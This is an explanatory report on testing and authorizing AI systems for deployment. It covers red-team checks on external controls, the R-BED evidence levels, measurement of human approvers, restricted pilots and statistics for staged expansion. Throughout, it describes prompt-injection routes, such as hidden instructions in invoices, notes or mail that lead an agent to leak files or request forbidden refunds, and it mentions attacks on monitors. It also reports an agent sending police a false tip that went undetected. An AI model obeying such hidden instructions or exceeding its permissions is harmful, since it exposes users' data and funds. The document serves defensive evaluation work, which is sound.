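The red team should use adaptive attacks and attack the external controls separately from the model. Suppose a filter in the chat window removes outside images from answers. If the model resists all 300 attacks in a test, the filter has nothing to remove, so the test doesn't show whether the filter works. Testers can check the filter by writing 300 dangerous answers by hand and feeding them straight into the chat window, as if the model had obeyed the attacker.

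R-BED grades each control at one of four levels. A control has to meet the conditions of every lower level before it can reach a higher one.

| Level | Requirement | The image filter |
|---|---|---|
| L0, present | The control exists and is on record | The chat window has a filter |
| L1, designed | Reviewers have confirmed that it works outside the model, that the model cannot bypass it, and that it fails safely | If the filter crashes, the window shows no answer |
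| L2, observed | Its test results meet limits set in advance | 300 dangerous answers cause no request to an outside address |
| L3, verified | An independent party has verified the test evidence | Internal audit repeats the test |

A control that supports a high-consequence claim must reach L2, and Srivastava expects L3. This prevents a team from taking credit for a safeguard just for installing it. A list of installed controls would not show whether a filter misses some image formats or lets answers through when it is overloaded.

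Testers can measure how much a control helps by running the same tests with it off and on. In one of Srivastava's invented examples, 12 of 40 failures cause harm without the control and 1 of 80 with it. The observed rates, 30% and 1.25%, suggest that the control prevents about 96% of the harm. He recommends a more cautious comparison between the upper bound on the harm rate with the control and the lower bound without it. By that measure, the control may leave as much as 41% of the harm.

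Two controls can also fail together. If one fails in 10% of attacks and the other in 20%, and their failures are independent, both fail in 2% of attacks. If they share a password, a supplier or a piece of code, both could fail in up to 10% of attacks. R-BED allows for this worse case unless evidence shows that the failures are independent.

The official also needs to know who ran the tests. R-BED has four levels of independence:

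- **I0:** the team that builds or operates the system.
- **I1:** a separate team in the same reporting line.
- **I2:** an independent function with its own reporting line, such as internal audit.
- **I3:** an external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome. A testing firm that hopes for the next contract may not qualify.

Evidence from I0 alone is not enough for a high-consequence system. But an independent test can still be wrong, and Srivastava lists as an untested hypothesis the claim that independent testers find failures that teams miss in their own systems.

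### Measure the human approver

Organisations often respond to a worrying finding by adding a person who approves each action. This safeguard needs testing like any other. To test the clerk who approves the payment agent's payments, testers can plant wrong payments among genuine ones, at the clerk's normal workload, and count how many wrong ones the clerk stops. If the clerk stops 36 of 40, the observed rate is 90%, but the lower bound at 95% confidence is 79%. If the team had required a rate of at least 80%, the test would not settle whether the clerk meets it.

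An approver who rejected everything would catch every planted error, so R-BED also measures how often the approver rejects correct actions. Other measures are how often the approver accepts recommendations that the testers know to be wrong, how long each check takes, and how quickly the approver raises an alarm. If the approver accepts almost everything within seconds, the approval is probably a formality. If the approver cannot block or reverse an action, the safeguard counts as refuted, whatever the detection rate. The team that runs the system cannot supply the measurement for a high-consequence claim.

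Srivastava acknowledges that such tests are costly and that people can game them. A clerk who hears about a test may check more carefully that week. A payment limit in software is cheaper to test, so human approval makes most sense for checks that software cannot do, such as confirming that a supplier did the work on the invoice.

### Sort the findings

Tests usually reveal some problems, and the team needs to know which ones prevent the launch. Under the DoD guide, if a scan produces any high or critical finding, administrators must keep working on the infrastructure or application. The data scientists then retest the model in case a repair changed how it works. If the team cannot repair a finding before launch, the official either refuses authorization or justifies the launch in the plan that tracks known weaknesses. This procedure suits vulnerability scans, which rate the severity of known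 software flaws. A scan will not detect that a hidden sentence can change a summary, so somebody has to judge how serious that flaw is.

R-BED sets eight rules for the record behind a clearance:

| Rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | The record names the person who authorizes the system and gives a date and an expiry |
| 2 | It states what would invalidate the authorization and how monitoring would detect this |
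| 3 | Full deployment requires that no material claim is refuted and that evidence supports every absolute prohibition; limits on failure rates precede the tests |
| 4 | Full deployment also requires that no high-consequence claim is unresolved |
| 5 | A restricted authorization states its scope, exposure, duration and population; if a high-consequence claim is refuted or unresolved, a tested external control must prevent the harm from reaching people |
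| 6 | A control counts only with evidence that it works, and limits on the system's authority sit outside the model |
| 7 | For high-consequence systems, some evidence comes from outside the building team, the approver is neither the evaluation owner nor the business owner, and the record cites any security and privacy assessments that apply |
| 8 | Residual risk appears as an upper bound or as an explicit statement that no estimate is possible; exceptions expire |

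Under rule 7, a finance director could not approve the finance department's payment agent if the possible loss were severe. Srivastava warns that the record the rules check can satisfy all eight and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor.

The rules suggest that a finding should block go-live if it disproves a claim the clearance depends on, leaves a high-consequence claim unresolved, or shows that staff could not notice or stop the damage. They also suggest that the repair can wait until after go-live if a tested control already prevents the harm and a named person has a date for fixing the problem.

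Suppose reviewers find three problems in the document assistant:

- **Titles of restricted documents:** the list of sources under an answer can include a title such as "Plan to close the Leeds office". This blocks go-live, because the title is text from a document that the employee may not open.
- **Incomplete logs:** the logs do not record which documents the assistant retrieved. This also blocks go-live, because after a leak nobody could find out who had seen what.
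- **An outdated library:** the program that reads uploaded images has a known weakness. The repair can wait until the end of January if the team disables image uploads and tests that they no longer work.

Testers have to repeat the permission test after the team removes the titles, because Srivastava treats every repair as a new claim that needs its own evidence.

An R-BED review ends in one of five outcomes. Deploy corresponds to a go-live clearance and Restrict to a restricted pilot. Remediate means the team must fix a deficiency and have it retested before the system's use can expand. Escalate passes the decision to someone with more authority and permits no new use in the meantime. Stop suspends or retires the system.

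### Test detection, shutdown and rollback

Some attacks may succeed after go-live, so the team also has to test its response. It contains a failure only if monitoring detects it, somebody acts in time, and the action works:

P(contained) = P(detected) × P(action in time, given detection) × P(success, given timely action)

In an invented example by Srivastava, the team contains 58% of failures with the most favourable figures (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 25% with the least favourable (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). Even an alarm that detects every failure is useless at night if nobody answers it then.

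Detecting what an AI system has done can take months. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days afterwards. The writer co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He recommends relying on logs from the systems the agent acts on, kept where the agent can't reach them, and treating the agent's own account as unproven.

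In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate agents. Companies that deploy agents can use them too. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend attacking the monitors as well as the other controls, and having a shutdown policy in case a monitor fails. They also suggest canaries, which are decoys that reveal when an agent has gone beyond its limits. For example, the company could place a document in its store that no employee may open, include an unusual phrase in it, and set an alarm to go off if that phrase ever appears in an answer.

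The team can then trigger the alarm without warning and time how long staff take to switch the assistant off. If 20 drills in a row succeed, the team can be 95% confident that the true success rate is above 86%.

Rollback, a return to an earlier version of the system, also needs a rehearsal. The DoD mentions containers, which package a model with the software it needs, as one way to make rollback possible. Restoring yesterday's document index can remove a poisoned file, but it cannot undo a disclosure. Detection and shutdown therefore only limit how many disclosures the document assistant makes, and the permission check has to prevent them.

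### What official guidance leaves to judgment

The DoD guide asks for extensive evidence. Its tables match known types of attack on AI systems with security controls such as access limits, logging and penetration testing, separately for the infrastructure and the model. But each organisation decides which controls are appropriate and feasible, and the guide says there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to which criteria are sufficient. In some cases an official may accept the risk of not monitoring a system, with a written justification and a formal exception to policy.

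NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI through overlays. According to NIST, an overlay selects controls from the catalogue, modifies them for a particular kind of system, and can specify details such as how often to scan. The agency plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. In October 2026 it renamed the project because an executive order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed a January outline as the newest draft.

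That outline covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applicants, so it would not cover the document assistant, which generates text. NIST assumes that the organisation already has a standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems, and adds measures for AI, such as threat modelling and tests for data leaks. It expects models to stay out of use until they meet "organization-defined quality metrics", which leaves the organisation to choose both the metrics and the passing scores.

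Under the October practices, organisations should carry out a structured risk assessment before deployment and deploy only once leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile assigns priorities from 1 to 3 to a list of security outcomes, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. These priorities help organisations plan their work but are not criteria for approval.

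| Guidance | Before approval | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| DoD guide | Authorized infrastructure, a security assessment of the model, scans and test results | Which controls apply and when the evidence is sufficient |
| NIST overlay outline | Standard controls for moderate impact, extra controls for AI, and metrics that the model must meet | The metrics and their values |
| October 2026 practices | A risk assessment, tested controls and approval by senior leaders | How much risk is acceptable |
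| R-BED | A status for every claim, tested controls and a record that satisfies eight rules | The limits on failure rates and the severity of each consequence |

None of these sources gives a failure rate that an organisation should tolerate, and a single figure would make little sense for both a summariser and a payment agent. Guidance can still require each organisation to choose its own figure before testing, as R-BED explicitly does. The DoD guide instead allows an official to see the results before deciding whether they are good enough, so an official under pressure to launch could easily approve a weak result.

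### A specimen go-live record

The last step is the written decision. If the team cannot estimate a risk, R-BED requires the record to say so, because a blank entry could pass for zero. Insurance does not count as a reduction in harm, since it pays for a loss without preventing it. For the document assistant, the record could read:

- **System:** document assistant 1.4, with the model, prompt, search service and chat window in the attached inventory.
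- **Decision:** go-live clearance for all 900 employees to find and summarise documents in the general store. Personnel files and decisions about employees are out of scope.
- **Access:** search and display with the employee's own permissions; no email, web access or changes to files.
- **Permissions:** supported. The search service gave the correct result for all 36 million pairs of employee and document. Internal audit repeated the test.
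- **Outside contact:** supported. 300 dangerous answers, fed directly into the chat window, caused no request to an outside address. Internal audit verified the results.
- **Hidden instructions:** supported within the 5% limit set on 2 November 2026. 7 of 300 attacks changed an answer; the upper bound is 4.3%.
- **Detection and shutdown:** staff switched the assistant off within 15 minutes in 20 of 20 unannounced drills.
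- **Open finding:** the platform team replaces the outdated image library by 31 January 2027. Image uploads stay disabled until then.
- **Residual risk:** a hidden instruction may mislead a reader, and employees may find files that somebody shared too widely. No estimate exists for the second risk.
- **Conditions and expiry:** the security team keeps logs of all retrieved documents. A new tool, data source or model requires a new decision. The clearance expires on 30 June 2027.
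- **Risk accepted by:** A. Moreau, chief operating officer, who neither owns nor tested the system, 14 December 2026.

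## When is a restricted pilot the right decision, and which limits reduce the risk?

Reviewers can answer some questions about an AI system only by watching people use it. Before launch, nobody knows how carefully clerks will check an agent's payments when they are busy, or what employees will ask an assistant to do with their mail. An organisation can collect this evidence in a restricted pilot, which limits users, data, permissions and time.

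A pilot is defensible if the missing evidence can only come from real use and the possible harm is small enough to absorb and easy enough to undo. For example, if an assistant drafts a clumsy reply, the employee can delete it. Running a pilot is not defensible when reviewers know of a way to cause serious harm and nobody has tested a control that blocks it. Under Srivastava's rules, no limit on the pilot's size can make up for the lack of a tested control.

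Evidence can also be missing because nobody has looked for it. For example, a team can test whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in invoices by giving it 300 test invoices in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where no real money moves. The team should run this test before any pilot, since it doesn't require real suppliers.

An organisation may have to delay a launch if a control is missing. According to UVic's *M365 Copilot license launch* (2025), the Canadian university moved its launch of Microsoft's Copilot assistant to May 2026 to install privacy and security tools first. The University of Helsinki instead began a Copilot pilot in which participants also classify content. The pilot runs through December 2026, after which the university will evaluate whether to offer the assistant more widely.

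### What a cap on users does

Suppose a company with 5,000 employees wants a mail assistant that reads incoming documents and can send replies by itself. Each employee handles 20 external documents per day. Over 30 days, a pilot with 50 users exposes the assistant to 50 × 20 × 30 = 30,000 documents, while full use exposes it to 3,000,000.

Suppose also that 1 document in 100,000 contains a hidden instruction to send a confidential file to an attacker, and that the assistant obeys 5% of these instructions. The expected number of thefts is then:

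Pilot: 30,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.015

Full use: 3,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 1.5

The chance of at least one theft is about 1.5% in the pilot and 78% in full use, so the cap on users protects against attackers who spread malicious documents at random.

An attacker who wants this company's files can send 20 malicious messages to one pilot user in an afternoon. If each message has a 5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. It would be the same if all 5,000 employees had the assistant. If the 20 messages share one wording and the assistant treats them alike, the probability could be as low as 5%, but an attacker who revises the wording after each failure could raise it above 64%.

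The attacker may not know who is in the pilot. If they write to 20 employees at random, the chance of a theft is only about 1%, because most messages go to people without the assistant. But writing to all 5,000 takes little more effort. Fifty of those messages would reach pilot users, and the chance that at least one works is about 92%. Keeping the list of participants secret therefore helps only against attackers who send few messages.

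A user cap limits the scale of the damage but does not block a route of attack. The mail assistant has a known route to a serious leak, so the company should not run this pilot, whether it has 50 users or five. It could run a pilot in which the assistant cannot send anything.

The choice of users matters as well as their number. Technical staff may notice strange behaviour sooner, but their accounts often have access to more systems. Executives' mailboxes may contain plans for mergers or dismissals. If the assistant inherits its user's access, 50 junior employees with ordinary accounts are safer than 50 managers. The group should still include people who do the kinds of work the company wants to learn about.

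### What the other limits do

The table shows how other limits would change the risk of theft in the pilot with 50 users. All figures are invented or follow from the invented figures above.

| Limit added to the pilot | Expected thefts from random attacks | Chance of theft if an attacker sends one user 20 messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 64% |
| The pilot lasts 15 days instead of 30 | 0.0075 | 64% |
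| The user approves every outgoing message and stops 90% of thefts | 0.0015 | 10% |
| The assistant reads mail only from known contacts, who send 1 in 50 of the malicious documents | 0.0003 | 0% from an unknown address, 64% from a known contact's hijacked account |
| The assistant cannot send anything | 0 | 0% |

**Duration.** A shorter pilot reduces the number of documents the assistant reads and gives attackers less time to study it, but it does not help against an attack on the first day. Duration matters more for losses that accumulate until somebody notices. Suppose an attacker takes control of a payment agent that can pay out at most 20,000 dollars a day. The company could lose 600,000 dollars over a pilot of 30 working days if nobody checks the payments, but only about one day's limit if staff check them every morning.

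The end date also needs enforcement. An organisation can set the pilot accounts to expire automatically, so that nobody has to remember to switch them off. It should also decide what happens to logs, copied files and anything stored in the assistant's memory, because an attacker could still reach them after the pilot ends.

**Untrusted inputs.** Limiting inputs reduces the chance of the failure itself, because the model cannot follow an attacker's instructions if it never receives them. For the mail assistant, software could block every message from an unknown sender before it reaches the model. The software would have to verify each sender's identity, since anyone can type a false name into an email. The limit would still fail if an attacker hijacked a customer's account, or if an employee copied text from a malicious website into an internal document.

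This limit also makes the pilot less informative. If the assistant reads no mail from strangers, a month without incidents doesn't show how it would handle such mail. The red team would have to test that separately.

Limits on data reduce the severity of a leak. If a user's mailbox contains 40,000 equally sensitive messages from eight years, and the pilot assistant can search only the latest 400, a successful attack exposes a hundredth as much. This limit is reliable if the older messages are left out of the assistant's search index. Telling staff not to paste in sensitive text is less reliable, because it depends on every user's judgement. Made-up data would remove the danger, but the team could then run the test in a sandbox instead of a pilot.

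The US Senate has relaxed its data limits in stages. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reports that in 2023 the Senate allowed three chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. In October 2025 it adopted a policy with separate tiers for non-sensitive and official data. It later approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT as the first tools in the official-data tier.

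**Permissions.** Removing a permission can close an attack route completely. The last row of the table shows no thefts because the assistant has no way to send a file. That holds only if testers have also ruled out indirect routes, such as images that load from outside websites. Even then, a hidden instruction could still make the assistant write a false summary.

Srivastava sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those with no external effect, those software can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those nobody can reverse. A cautious pilot could let the agent take automatically reversible actions without approval, require approval for actions that take effort to reverse, and block irreversible ones. For the mail assistant, moving a message to another folder is easy to reverse, while sending a file to a stranger is irreversible.

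**Human approval** reduces the chance that a failure becomes harm. If the user stops 90% of the thefts, each malicious message has a 0.5% chance of succeeding instead of 5%, and the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 10%. If the user stops only 70%, that chance rises to 26%. These figures also assume that the user's mistakes are independent, but an attacker may write a message that deceives both the assistant and its user, for example by disguising the theft as a routine request from an auditor.

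Human approval of an agent's actions is often easier in a pilot than at full scale. Five clerks can check every payment when the agent proposes ten a day, but perhaps not when it proposes a thousand. If the pilot's safety depends on careful checks, the organisation cannot assume that they will work as well after the pilot.

### A refund agent with invented test results

Srivastava works through a pilot decision for a customer-support agent. The system and all the counts are invented, so the example shows how his rules work but provides no evidence that they make systems safer.

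The agent answers questions about a shop's policies, reads the account of the customer who has logged in, and can start refunds up to a set amount after approval. It also retrieves notes that may contain text from untrusted sources. The review considers four claims:

- A retrieved note cannot override the refund policy.
- A check on the server rejects refunds over the limit, whatever the model writes.
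- No unauthorized refund is ever completed.
- The agent shows account data only to the customer it belongs to.

Before testing, the team sets a maximum failure rate of 10% for the server check and the protection of account data. This rate applies only to a pilot with human approval, and Srivastava notes that a general release would need a far lower one. The claims about notes and unauthorized refunds allow no failures.

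In the first tests, 3 of 20 notes with hidden instructions make the agent request a refund over the limit. This refutes the claim that notes cannot override the policy. The agent's reply to the customer can look correct even when the agent makes the forbidden request.

The team then bypasses the model's judgement and forces 25 requests for refunds over the limit. None goes through, but the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.7%, which is above 10%. The team also ran this test on its own system and has not tested how quickly staff would notice a failure. The claim about the server check is therefore unresolved, and the agent has to stay in a sandbox.

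Srivastava calculates these bounds from two-sided 95% intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. The one-sided formula gives a bound of 11.3% for 25 clean trials, which is also too high.

The team then adds an independent authorization service on the server. A reviewer from outside the team repeats the attack, and the model still makes forbidden requests. But the service stops all 60 forced refunds, which lowers the upper bound to 6.0%. All 60 forced attempts to read another customer's account also fail. Staff intervene within the agreed time in all 10 drills, although the lower bound on their success rate is only 69%.

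These results support the claims about the server check and account data within the 10% limit. Full deployment remains blocked because there is no evidence from realistic use that unauthorized refunds are never completed. Srivastava cites only this missing evidence, but a strict reading of his rules would also block full deployment because notes can still override the policy inside the model.

The decision authorizes a 30-day pilot on 5% of support tickets. People still approve refunds, staff compare attempted refunds with completed ones every day, and the team holds a drill every week. The authorization ends early if a refund over the limit is completed, a drill fails, or the team changes the version of the model, a tool or the authorization service.

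The 5% share limits how many customers the agent can affect. If the shop assigns tickets to the pilot at random, an attacker who opens 20 tickets still has a 64% chance of reaching the agent at least once. The protection against this attacker comes from two controls outside the model, the authorization service and a separate control that restricts every account query to the logged-in customer.

The upper bound of 6.0% is not very reassuring by itself. If 6% of forced refunds got through, an attacker who caused 20 forbidden requests would have a 71% chance of at least one success. The limits per refund and per day would contain the financial loss, but disclosing another customer's data is irreversible, and the upper bound for that failure is also 6.0%. The account rule is ordinary software, so the team could reduce this uncertainty by testing it much more thoroughly before the pilot.

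### Official rules for tests and pilots

US federal practice distinguishes testing a system from piloting it on real work. Under the U.S. Army's *Amplifying Guidance for an Interim Authorization to Test* (2024), officials grant an interim authorization only when a specific test requires live data or the operational environment, and nobody may use the system for operational purposes during the authorization period. *Interim Authority to Test (IATT) Process for the Army* (2019), a summary on a personal blog, adds that the team should first test and satisfy all applicable controls, except those it can test only in the operational environment.

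A company could draw the same distinction between a test and a pilot for its payment agent. In a test, the agent reads real invoices and proposes payments, but clerks ignore the proposals and pay suppliers as usual. In a pilot, the clerks use the proposals. The test prevents the agent's mistakes from causing wrong payments, but data could still leak because the agent reads real bank details.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has a separate rule for AI pilots in memorandum M-25-21. The memo covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to public services. Agencies must follow minimum practices for such uses, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal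 Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, exempts pilots from these practices under four conditions:

- The pilot has a limited scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can choose whether to take part, with enough notice to make an informed decision.
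- The agency applies the minimum practices where practicable.

The exemption does not replace the security decision. Vought states in footnotes that agencies must still follow the requirements for an authorization to operate, and that accepting the risk of an AI use is a separate process. A pilot may therefore need both the chief AI officer's certification and an authorizing official's approval.

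The four conditions set no maximum number of users or days. They also don't require a tested control for a known route to serious harm, so an agency could meet the condition on scale with a small but dangerous pilot. The security authorization would have to prevent such a pilot. Before relying on the memo, agencies should check that it is still in force, since OMB can replace it, as it replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21.

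Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers real-world tests of certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, before they go on the market. A national authority must approve the developer's test plan. The test may last no longer than necessary and at most six months, with a possible extension of six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent and can withdraw. The testers must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. Unlike a cap on users, this last condition limits the kind of harm a test can cause.

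### Copilot in the House of Representatives

In March 2024 the US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft Copilot. According to Reuters' *US Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot, Axios reports* (2024), the House's Office of Cybersecurity saw a risk that the assistant would leak House data to cloud services the House had not approved. Capping the number of users would not have removed this risk, because any user could have caused a leak.

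The House reversed its position in September 2025 by announcing a one-year Copilot pilot. Officials had spent more than two years examining AI tools, and a working group had tested ChatGPT with dozens of House offices, according to FedScoop's *House staffers will have access to Microsoft Copilot this fall* (2025).

Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025) reports that the House offered up to 6,000 licences to a limited number of staff in each office. Technical staff started testing in June, with early adopters and leadership staff due to follow from September. The assistant could connect to users' email and stored files and, according to the announcement, would have "heightened legal and data protections".

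Those protections address the reason for the ban more directly than the cap does. If 6,000 people each handled 20 outside documents a day, as in the mail assistant example, they would expose the system to 3.6 million documents in 30 days, more than in the invented company's full launch. A pilot of this size must rely mainly on its data and permission limits for its safety.

The House also has guidelines for its staff, which generally limit AI to non-sensitive tasks and internal work, according to Newsmax's *Senate Green Lights ChatGPT, Copilot for Staff* (2026), which relays New York Times reporting. Staff need a supervisor's approval for more advanced uses, such as drafting messages to constituents, and may not enter constituents' personal information into chatbots. But an assistant connected to a mailbox might retrieve a constituent's message without anyone typing it in, so the ban on entering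 personal information would need support from a technical limit.

Access to Copilot soon widened. At a hearing on 17 December 2025, published in the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026), Representative Stephanie Bice said that 150 members' offices had licences. She expected licences to be available to every member, committee, leadership and support office in January.

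The House Chief Administrative Officer's *Semiannual Report* (2026) records that the House released a secure AI chatbot to all staff in June 2026 after "a successful pilot". Its announcement does not identify the chatbot as Copilot or explain how officials measured success. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that follows Congress's use of AI, told FedScoop that neither chamber publishes its requirements for approving AI tools. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the House tested a control against the leaks that led to the ban, or whether the pilot's results justified wider access.

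## What can a pilot show, and when may it be widened?

A pilot gives good evidence about events that happen often while it runs, and poor evidence about events that are rare or have not happened yet. Suppose the company in the earlier example has removed the mail assistant's ability to send anything. The assistant summarises incoming documents, drafts replies and moves messages between folders, and 50 employees use it for 30 days.

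### What staff can measure

Ordinary errors happen every day, so staff can count them during a pilot. If a reviewer checks 1,000 randomly chosen summaries and finds a wrong date or amount in 20, the error rate is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2% to 3.1%. A pilot also shows how employees use their permissions. Some may ask the assistant to search a shared mailbox that the clearance does not cover, and sandbox testers are unlikely to think of every such request.

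Monitoring also needs to be tested under real working conditions. If 50 users generate six false alarms a day, 5,000 would generate about 600, and staff who investigate all six may ignore most of the 600. Legal guidance on contracts for agent pilots, published by Mondaq, distinguishes between oversight in theory, where a person could stop the agent, and oversight in practice, where that person has a real chance of learning that they should. It suggests that the share of errors human reviewers catch may matter as much as the agent's error rate.

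Rare events are harder to measure. Suppose the assistant processes 30,000 documents in the pilot and never moves a confidential message into a shared folder. By the formula for clean trials, the failure rate is below about 0.0001 per document at 95% confidence. With 5,000 users, the assistant would process 3,000,000 documents in the same period, so the clean pilot is compatible with anything from zero to about 300 such incidents.

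The figure of 300 assumes that staff noticed every incident. If they notice only one in ten, the bound rises to 0.001 per document, or 3,000 incidents. The calculation also treats the documents as independent trials. But a fault might occur only in an old type of mailbox, and so affect all of one employee's messages and none of another's. The pilot then amounts to 50 trials, one for each employee, instead of 30,000, and the upper bound on the share of employees with the fault is 5.8%, or about 290 of 5,000 people.

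### Attackers who have not come yet

A pilot that nobody attacks gives no evidence about how often attacks succeed. If a is the share of documents that are malicious and s is the share of malicious documents that succeed, the chance of seeing no successful attack in n documents is (1 − a × s)^n. When a is zero, this chance is 1 for every value of s, so even an assistant that obeys every hidden instruction would pass the pilot.

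A pilot that contains few attacks gives little evidence of how an assistant handles them. In the earlier example, 1 document in 100,000 was malicious, so about 74% of pilots with 30,000 documents would contain no malicious documents. An assistant that always obeys hidden instructions would therefore have a clean pilot about 74% of the time, and one that obeys 5% of them would have a clean pilot about 98.5% of the time. A clean result does little to distinguish the two assistants.

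The attack rate may also rise after launch. An attack that takes weeks to develop is more likely to be worth the effort against a tool with 5,000 users, or a product with millions of customers, than against an unannounced pilot with fifty users.

The choice of participants often makes the results look better too. Volunteers tend to be more interested in the tool than their colleagues, and pilot users often receive training that later users do not. If trained volunteers overlook 1 wrong summary in 10 and other employees overlook 3 in 10, an assistant that makes errors at the same rate will do three times as much harm after launch. Volunteers who dislike the assistant may stop using it, so most of the later data may come from satisfied users.

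The company can reduce this bias by drawing participants at random from every department, following up with those who drop out, and giving the last group only the training that everyone will receive. A fully random sample is impossible where participants must consent, as in the European tests described earlier, but the team should at least compare those who accepted with those who declined.

### How much further use a clean pilot supports

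Organisations often widen a system's use after a clean pilot. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a formal argument for when this is reasonable, developed for self-driving vehicles. A company would need 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that such vehicles cause no more deaths per mile than the average US driver. The paper instead argues for a smaller claim, that the vehicles will probably have no accident during a limited further period. If that period passes safely, it supports the same claim about a longer one.

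*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type might make 1,000 test flights before certification and between 100 million and a billion flights in its lifetime. The tests cannot support a prediction for the whole lifetime, but they may support one for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying.

In the model, the assessor starts with a probability P that the system has no fault of the kind in question. Evidence from design and testing has to justify P before operation begins. With probability 1 − P the system does have a fault, and it fails with some unknown probability q each time somebody uses it. After n uses without a failure, the probability of a further k × n uses without one is:

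[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^((k + 1)n)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n]

The method uses whichever value of q gives the lowest confidence, so the assessor does not have to guess it. Suppose the company is 92% sure that the mail assistant cannot move a confidential message into a shared folder. After a pilot of 30,000 clean documents, it wants to process another 150,000. The worst case is a fault that occurs about once in 80,000 documents. Such a fault has a 69% chance of staying hidden during the pilot, but only an 11% chance of staying hidden through all 180,000 documents. A more frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a rarer one would probably stay hidden for longer. Even in this worst case, the company can be 95% confident of no incident in the next 150,000 documents.

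Bishop and colleagues calculate the prior probability P that an assessor needs for different amounts of further operation:

| Further use, as a multiple of past use | P needed for 95% confidence | P needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The last row represents an expansion from 50 users to 5,000 for another 30 days. Here a clean pilot adds almost nothing to the company's confidence in the full launch. To be 95% confident after the pilot, the company must have been about 95% confident before it. If it started at 92%, it would reach only 92.4%.

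Growth in stages uses the evidence better. The following plan never lets a stage exceed five times the documents already processed without an incident:

| Stage | Users | Days | Documents in this stage | Clean documents before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 50 | 30 | 30,000 | 0 |
| First expansion | 250 | 30 | 150,000 | 30,000 |
| Second expansion | 1,500 | 30 | 900,000 | 180,000 |
| All employees | 5,000 | 54 | 5,400,000 | 1,080,000 |

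The company reaches full use after three months. The stages make it more likely that a fault will appear while 250 people, rather than 5,000, are using the assistant. The probability that a fault exists at the start is 8% whichever plan the company chooses.

A growing system also uses up its allowance faster. In one of the researchers' examples, running five vehicles for 24 months supports 600 further vehicle-months, which would last those five vehicles ten years. If the company instead adds ten vehicles a month, the allowance lasts only about 10 months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the allowance never falls below 15.4 months.

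### Where the argument stops working

How much a pilot can show depends on the prior probability that the system has no faults. Few people could defend that claim for a language model. Bishop and colleagues do not expect complex systems built on machine learning to be fault-free, but consider it more plausible for a simple safety monitor in a controlled setting. The same reasoning favours external controls, because a company can have good grounds for 92% confidence in a short program that blocks moves into shared folders, but hardly in the model's own judgement.

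Confidence that a system fails very rarely can be enough, even without confidence that it has no faults, provided that the failure rate adds little risk over the period in question. In the last stage of the mail assistant's plan, a rate of 1 failure in a billion documents adds about half a percentage point of risk. A rate of 1 in 100 million adds about five points, which is as much as the total risk the company was willing to take.

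Small doubts about a system matter a lot early on. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) gives the example of a 90% chance that a system's failure probability is 1 in 10 million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the 10% chance. He argues that "surprise-free" operation under strict monitoring rightly reduces such doubt. Surprises can include near misses, such as when the assistant tries to move a message and the control blocks it.

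The model also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Bishop and colleagues warn against predicting winter driving from summer data. Similarly, a finance team would learn little from a July pilot about how the system would handle the annual accounts in January.

These assumptions hold even less well for attacks. Attackers learn from failed attempts, so their chance of success can rise from one attempt to the next. They can copy a message that works and send it to every user on the same day, so the system's failures are not independent. They may also wait for the wider launch, in which case the pilot's documents do not resemble the later ones. The multiples in the table therefore suit accidental errors. For attacks, the company has to rely on adaptive tests and external controls, however many clean documents it has counted.

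Evidence from an earlier setting can help in a new one, but only up to a point. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a car that has completed 200 scenarios without failure in its new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, after which the benefit levels off. The new setting in this example is milder, with 9% of its scenarios adverse compared with 14% in the old one, whereas a public launch may well move a system into a harsher setting.

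In the basic model, a single failure removes all the confidence the clean record built up. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable for an early accident in a system that should almost never have one. The company could apply the same rule to leaks while tolerating a stated rate of clumsy summaries.

### Deciding the rules before the pilot starts

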